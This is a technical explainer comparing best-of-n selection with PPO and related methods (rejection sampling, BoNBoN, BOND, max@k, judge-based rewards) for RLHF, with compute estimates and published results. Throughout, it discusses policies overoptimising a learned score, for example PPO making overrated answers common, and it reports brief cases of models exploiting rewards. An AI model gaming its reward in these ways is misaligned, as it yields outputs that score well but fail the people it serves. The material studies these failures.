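The compute used in a real training run gives a better estimate of the break-even point than the count of sampled answers in the first section. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days, or 27.6 million GPU-seconds, to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO.

Assume that generating one answer takes one GPU-second and that scoring is free. Best-of-16 draws 15 more answers per query than a trained model does, so it uses 15 extra GPU-seconds. The training run has paid for itself after

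$$\frac{320 \times 86{,}400}{15} = 1{,}843{,}200 \text{ queries}$$

A service with 10,000 queries a day would reach this point in about six months, and one with a million a day in less than two days.

The general formula, for a training cost T, a cost g for generating each answer and a cost s for scoring it, is

$$Q = \frac{T}{(n-1)\,g + n\,s}$$

The last term has n instead of n − 1 because a trained model does not use F once it is deployed. Scoring time affects the break-even much less than the choice of n does. If scoring takes a tenth of a GPU-second, the break-even at n = 16 falls to 1.67 million queries.

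| n | Extra answers per query | Break-even with free scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 9.2 million queries |
| 16 | 15 | 1.84 million |
| 64 | 63 | 0.44 million |

This calculation should use the n whose answers people like as much as the PPO model's. If PPO is only as good as best-of-4, a developer should use the first row, even if best-of-16 is also available. If people prefer best-of-64 to anything PPO has produced, as they did in WebGPT, the table shows how much extra compute the better answers require, but that isn't a reason to switch to PPO.

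Two of the assumptions can change the break-even point by a factor of ten or more. A short summary may take much less than a GPU-second when a server generates many answers at once. At a tenth of a GPU-second, the break-even point for best-of-16 rises to 18.4 million queries. Ten training runs to find good settings have the same effect, as does retraining the policy each time the developer refits F. Small models lower the break-even point because they now take little compute to train. The project by Spangher and colleagues used about 8.6 hours on Google's TPU chips per run, judging by its totals. If one answer again takes one second on such a chip, a run of that length breaks even after about 2,100 queries at n = 16. These were short runs with two-billion-parameter models, which would probably take less than a second per answer, so the true number is higher.

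### Conditions that favour each method

The choice often depends on access to the model's weights or on response time rather than on computation. Many developers use a model through an interface that returns text but gives no access to the weights, so they can use best-of-n but not PPO. Best-of-n needs only several samples and a scoring function, which can be a much smaller model on the developer's own machine. However, generating and scoring those samples can take too long for some applications, which rules out best-of-n.

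When a developer has only just fitted F and has not yet tested it on fresh human judgments, best-of-n with a small n is the safer way to start. PPO can raise the score much further, and in doing so it can turn a rare bad answer into the usual one. It does not obviously do more damage for each point of score gained, since Stiennon et al. and Gao et al. found fairly similar quality from the two methods at equal scores.

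With best-of-n, if reviewers find a problem with the scoring function, the developer can correct it and keep using the same language model, whereas a policy trained with PPO would need another training run.

| Condition | Favours best-of-n | Favours PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Query volume | below the break-even point, as in research or a small service | well above it |
| Delay allowed | users can wait for n answers and their scores, or the work runs overnight | the first words have to appear at once |
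| Access to weights | none, or no staff and hardware for training | full access, with memory for several models |
| Trust in F | new, rarely tested or often refitted | holds up on the policy's own answers, with reviewers checking later checkpoints |
| Need for variety | users ask repeatedly for different ideas | one good answer is enough |
| Ease of reversal | the setting must be adjustable at any time, even for each query | returning to a saved version is quick enough |

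## Using selection and training together

Developers can combine best-of-n with training. Best-of-n can supply training data or serve as the target that a policy learns to imitate. Developers can also apply best-of-n to a policy already trained with PPO, or train a policy to improve the best of several answers instead of the average one.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning turns selected answers into training data. One round has four steps.

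1. Sample K answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them with F and keep the highest-scoring answer.
3. Fine-tune the model to imitate these winners, with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning.
4. Collect comparisons of the new model's answers, refit F and start again.

The third step needs no value model, clipping or KL penalty. With K = 4, a single sample from a model that imitated the winners perfectly would follow the best-of-4 distribution.

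The next round starts from that improved distribution. Each draw is now equivalent to the best of four original draws, so choosing the best of four again gives best-of-16, and a third round gives best-of-64. Overoptimisation can therefore begin after very few rounds if the developer skips the fourth step. If C contains the invented fact from the earlier example, true quality falls from 0.20 to 0.18 after one round and to −0.63 after two.

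In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported collecting over a million comparisons, fitting one scoring function for helpfulness and another for safety, and training five successive versions of its chat model. It used only rejection sampling until the fourth version, then ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model before sampling again. Rejection sampling draws many answers per prompt from a fixed model, while PPO draws one answer per prompt from a model that keeps changing. Meta noted that repeating the rounds reduces this difference.

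The third version learned only from answers sampled from the second, and it got worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and says this solved the problem, but gives no figures. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models learned from the best of them. This way, a small model can learn to give answers it would hardly ever have produced itself, which best-of-n on its own samples cannot achieve.

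In the PPO stage, the reward was the safety score if the prompt was risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta chose this threshold using test data, where 89 per cent of the answers scoring below it were unsafe, but 45 per cent of the unsafe answers scored above it. The KL weight was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, for a total of about 18 to 37 hours.

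Meta kept rejection sampling for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and added the highest-scoring ones to the supervised fine-tuning data. The "Best of N" training in the earlier ranking of seventeen algorithms was the same method with fewer samples.

### Training a policy to match best-of-n

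Training a model to imitate the best-of-n winners would reproduce best-of-n exactly if data were unlimited, but Gui and colleagues found that with a realistic amount it barely improved on the starting model. This method also discards the losing answers, which contain information about what to avoid.

Their method, BoNBoN, keeps the best answer y₊ and the worst answer y₋ of each n draws, and minimises

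$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi(y_+ \mid x)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi(y_- \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)} - c_n\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is ordinary imitation of the winners. The second widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the best and worst answers by a target amount, c_n. Best-of-n raises the log-probability of an answer with rank u by (n − 1) ln u plus a constant, and averaging this over the best and worst of n draws gives

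$$c_n = (n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

For n = 8, the target is 18.15 nats. The developer does not have to tune it, because it depends only on n.

If the second term is used alone, a policy can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. The lost probability goes to other answers, and in the experiments it tended to go to very long ones. The imitation term prevents this by keeping the better answer likely. Gui and colleagues set α to 0.005, which made the two terms contribute about equally.

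Tests of the method used Reddit summaries and the HH conversations, with Pythia-2.8B as the model. With n = 8, the trained model beat the starting model about 85 per cent of the time on the conversations, close to the 88.9 per cent that the formula gives for real best-of-8. DPO and IPO needed much larger changes in behaviour to reach similar win rates, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of the answers. The experiment used an off-the-shelf scoring function in place of the true preferences throughout, so it shows that a model can learn to imitate best-of-n, but not that people would like the result as much as these figures suggest.

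Google DeepMind developed a similar method that draws new samples during training. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, minimise a weighted average of two KL divergences:

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_n)$$

Minimising the first divergence amounts to imitating winners. It pushes the policy to cover every answer that best-of-n might return, and can spread its probability too widely. The second pushes the policy towards answers that are very likely under best-of-n, at the risk of losing variety. If ties never occur, minimising the second is the same as maximising

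$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\ln u(y)] - \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the usual RLHF objective with the logarithm of an answer's rank in place of its score, and with a KL weight set by n (1/3 for n = 4). Moving an answer from the 10th to the 20th percentile raises the logarithm as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th, so training mostly steers the policy away from bad answers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the method is harder to exploit for this reason and because it uses only the order of the scores. The method doesn't help in the running example, where the invented fact has the highest rank.

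The system estimates an answer's rank by sampling answers from the reference policy and counting how many score no higher. In a test on summarising news articles, Sessa and colleagues used 16 such samples per prompt and aimed to match best-of-8 selection. Giving the two divergences equal weight reduced both. Training the policy only to imitate winning answers left its own answers at noticeably lower ranks.

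A large n makes errors in the estimated ranks matter more. Suppose the system ranks an answer at the 97th percentile when it belongs at the 95th. With n = 2, the training target gives this answer 2 per cent too much probability, but with n = 64, it gives the answer 3.7 times the correct probability. Sessa and colleagues therefore propose training the policy towards best-of-2, using the trained policy as the new starting point, and repeating. Four rounds correspond to best-of-16. As with rejection sampling, someone still has to decide when to stop.

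### Selecting from a policy that has already been trained

Best-of-n adds less after PPO if training has brought the scores of the policy's answers closer together. For example, if the scores are normally distributed and PPO raises their mean by 1.5 points and halves their standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, best-of-4 then adds 0.51 points on average instead of 1.03. The combination still scores higher than either method alone.

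Light training does not always reduce the gain from best-of-n selection. In the running example, best-of-4 adds 0.71 points to the reference policy's mean score and 0.74 to that of the ideal policy at β = 1, which spreads its probability more evenly over the three answers. With heavier training the gain shrinks, to 0.40 at β = 0.5 and almost nothing at β = 0.1, where nearly every draw is C.

Training can also make rare good answers even rarer, so that selection often misses them. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 50 per cent of the time and a hard one 2 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.1 per cent. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average success rate from 26 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts and a perfect way to recognise a solution, training lowers the average from 96 to 56 per cent, because the trained model usually fails the hard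 problem on all 128 attempts.

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured a milder version of this effect. They used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming problems, rewarding each program for the share of unit tests it passed.

| | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 128 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 128 attempts |
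|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.1% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| After training | 25.7% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |

Entropy also fell sharply, which is consistent with the model having lost variety. The losses at 128 attempts are only about two points, and the trained model was ahead at the small numbers of attempts that are practical for most developers. Unit tests also identify correct programs far more reliably than a learned score identifies good answers, so the losses might look different with F as the selector.

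Raising the sampling temperature restores some variety. *Llama 2* reports that a temperature between 1.2 and 1.3 gave the highest scores when Meta sampled 10 to 100 answers from the chat model after RLHF. Meta had to readjust the temperature as training progressed.

A further risk of using the same F for both steps is that PPO makes the answers that F overrates more common, and selection by F then favours them again. Developers who combine the two would do better to select with a second function, fitted to new comparisons of the trained policy's answers, and to have human reviewers check the results with a small n before trying a larger one.

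### Training for the best of several answers

If users will see the best of k answers, training can optimize for that directly with the max@k objective, which is the expected highest reward among k answers rather than the expected reward of one.

The change affects only the reward that each sample receives. From a group of n sampled answers, the system takes every subset of k that contains answer i, finds the highest reward in each, and adds these up:

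$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{\substack{S \ni i \\ |S| = k}} \max_{j \in S} F(x, y_j)$$

The policy gradient then uses r̃ᵢ in place of F(x,yᵢ). Sorting the answers makes the sum easy to compute, much as in the method for estimating best-of-n from a single batch. With draws of A, B, B and C and k = 2, the rewards change as follows:

| Answer | Ordinary reward | Ordinary advantage | max@2 reward | max@2 advantage |
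|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| B (each) | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training pushes A down harder than B, but max@2 gives both the same push, because replacing an A with a B in this group never raises the total of the higher scores from each pair. Only C gets a different push. Training therefore concentrates on the best answers, and a policy loses little by also trying approaches that usually fail.

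Bagirov and colleagues credit Walder and Karkhanis with this estimator, which assumes that the samples come from the current policy. Later updates on the same batch need a correction. The exact correction multiplies the probability ratios of all k answers in each subset, which takes too much computation to do for every subset. Because the ratios stay close to 1, Bagirov and colleagues replace each product with 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1.

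The model was trained on eight samples per problem and evaluated on the average share of tests passed, both by a single program and by the best of 128.

| | CodeContests, 1 program | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, 1 program | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| max@k | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

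The new objective, max@k, makes single answers somewhat worse but improves the result from 128 answers. It beat four other methods with the same aim on four of five test sets, by statistically significant margins of up to 3.7 points. Its advantage over ordinary training is less certain, because ordinary GRPO reached 0.627 with 128 programs on LiveCodeBench when it ran for four passes through the data instead of one, which was higher than max@k after one pass.

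These experiments all used unit tests as the reward. With a learned score, an objective that counts only the highest-scoring answer would also favour a policy that occasionally produces an answer that F scores far too high. Bagirov and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show whether the gains carry over to RLHF.

### Learned scores in recent recipes

In September 2026, Amazon published an unusually complete training recipe, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The team trained the open GLM-4.5-Air-Base model, which has 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. They began with supervised fine-tuning, continued with reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and ended with RLHF. They put RLHF last because they considered the learned preference score the most exploitable reward and wanted to limit how long the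 policy trains against it. They point out that this order does not protect earlier gains, since every stage changes the same weights.

The reward came from an open scalar function, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, so human preferences entered only through data that others had collected. Chang and colleagues added the stage because answers had grown longer during earlier training without becoming more useful, and because no earlier reward had checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content.

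Choosing training prompts was difficult. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts damaged coding and instruction following. On HelpSteer3 prompts, which are more varied, the score rose slowly while scientific reasoning got worse. Prompts with complex instructions or tool use did not work because the function's scores did not reflect whether an answer met all the requirements. The final run used GRPO on 75,815 filtered HH-RLHF prompts.

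To discourage long answers, a length penalty lowered the score of any over-length answer that had a positive score and left negative scores unchanged. The penalty therefore depends on a zero point that has no meaning in a Bradley-Terry function. The preferred answers in HH-RLHF average −4.23 under the Skywork function, so the penalty may rarely apply on some prompts, although the policy's own answers may well score higher.

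The published training curves show the reward, the mean answer length and the score on a separate set of prompts, and mark iteration 29, the released version. The reward and the score both come from the function that the run was optimising, so neither can be used to detect overoptimisation. Arena-Hard v2, a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 compares a model's answers with those of an old GPT-4, provides better evidence. The win rate rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. On creative writing, Amazon's model still trails the official GLM-4.5-Air, which scores 60.3 per cent.

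Chang and colleagues report that the other benchmarks they monitored during the stage changed by at most 1.3 points, but their overall results show a larger drop on Seal-0, a web search test, from 54.0 before RLHF to 51.4 afterwards.

JetBrains trained Mellum 2, its coding model, without preference scores. Kojic and colleagues say a program can check the answers to all of their roughly 260,000 training prompts, so they avoid a learned reward function, whose noise could dominate the gradient. Their description of the system is slightly less strict, because its reward services include a language model that grades free-form answers. They also left out the KL penalty, as other recent projects with verifiable rewards have done.

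Checkable rewards also missed some problems. In an early run, the version of Mellum 2 meant to answer directly began to reason at length, often using words such as "wait" and "hmm". The checker tested only whether the final result was correct, so it did not penalize this. Kojic and colleagues reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many such words, and the average number of these words in mathematics answers fell from 7.3 to 0.6.

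Another way to avoid human comparisons is to write down in advance what a good answer needs. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a rubric for each prompt and another model write programs to check explicit rules, such as a word limit. A language model graded each answer against the rubric and gave it an overall mark, and the reward combined both with the program results. The overall mark, the vaguest part of the reward, was given less weight as training went on. Training GLM-4.7-Flash this way raised its Arena-Hard v2 score from 28.3 to 47.8. Weng and colleagues also cite 2026 reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large developers use rubrics, written judgments and programs as rewards.

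Human comparisons remain central in story writing, where no program can check the result. The scoring function in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) writes out its reasoning before choosing between two stories. It was first trained on a stronger model's written judgments. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the story that people preferred, starting with the comparisons on which the stronger model was inconsistent or affected by the order of the stories. The finished function provided the reward for training a model to write stories.

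This kind of training can make a small judge much more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports 60.0 per cent accuracy for an off-the-shelf judge, 64.7 per cent after imitating a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2 per cent after GRPO. The labels came from a gold judge that agreed with readers' votes on 79 per cent of story pairs. That agreement was measured on existing stories, so the gold judge may be less reliable on stories from a policy that has learned to get high scores from it.

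### Turning a judge's comparisons into rewards

A generative judge usually compares two answers, but PPO and GRPO need a number for each answer. The common solution is to compare each answer with a reference answer and use the probability the judge gives to its verdict as the reward. When the judge writes out its reasoning first, this probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, whether the difference between the answers is large or small.

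In *RRC* (August 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues proposed counting wins instead. In one version, the judge compares the sampled answers with each other, and each answer's reward is proportional to the number it beats. If the verdicts form a cycle, this version drops the ones with the least support. In the other version, the judge compares every answer with a fixed set of anchors, answers written by a reference policy. The number of anchors an answer beats is an estimate of its rank among that policy's answers, the same quantity that BOND uses.

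Researchers fitted eight-billion-parameter judge models and a scalar scoring function to the human comparisons in HelpSteer3, then used each to train a Llama model of the same size with GRPO.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar head | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Probability of the judge's verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
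| Wins against the other samples | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, majority of 8 verdicts | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the judge's probabilities and its win counts, because both rewards come from judges trained on the same data. The scalar function was at a disadvantage because it learned only from the labels, while the judges also learned from the labellers' written reasons. Language models graded the two chat tests, so these results do not establish that people would notice the improvement.

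Counting wins takes a lot of computation. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 judgments, and comparing each answer with eight anchors takes 128, so using anchors requires fewer judgments only when there are fewer than eight of them. Taking the majority of eight verdicts for each anchor comparison raises the total to 1,024 judgments per prompt, each with its own written reasoning. Eight or 16 anchors gave most of the gain, and with 256 the results stopped improving or got slightly worse.

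### What closed laboratories do not publish

Chang and colleagues complain that even developers of open models often leave out details another team would need to repeat their training. Closed laboratories publish less. For their current flagship models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how many human comparisons they collected, the weight of the learned score among their other rewards, or the KL weight and stopping rule. They also generally do not say whether a product samples several answers and shows the user only the best. OpenAI named users' clicks as one of GPT-4o's rewards only after the update had gone wrong. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how closely the most widely used models follow any of the methods above.
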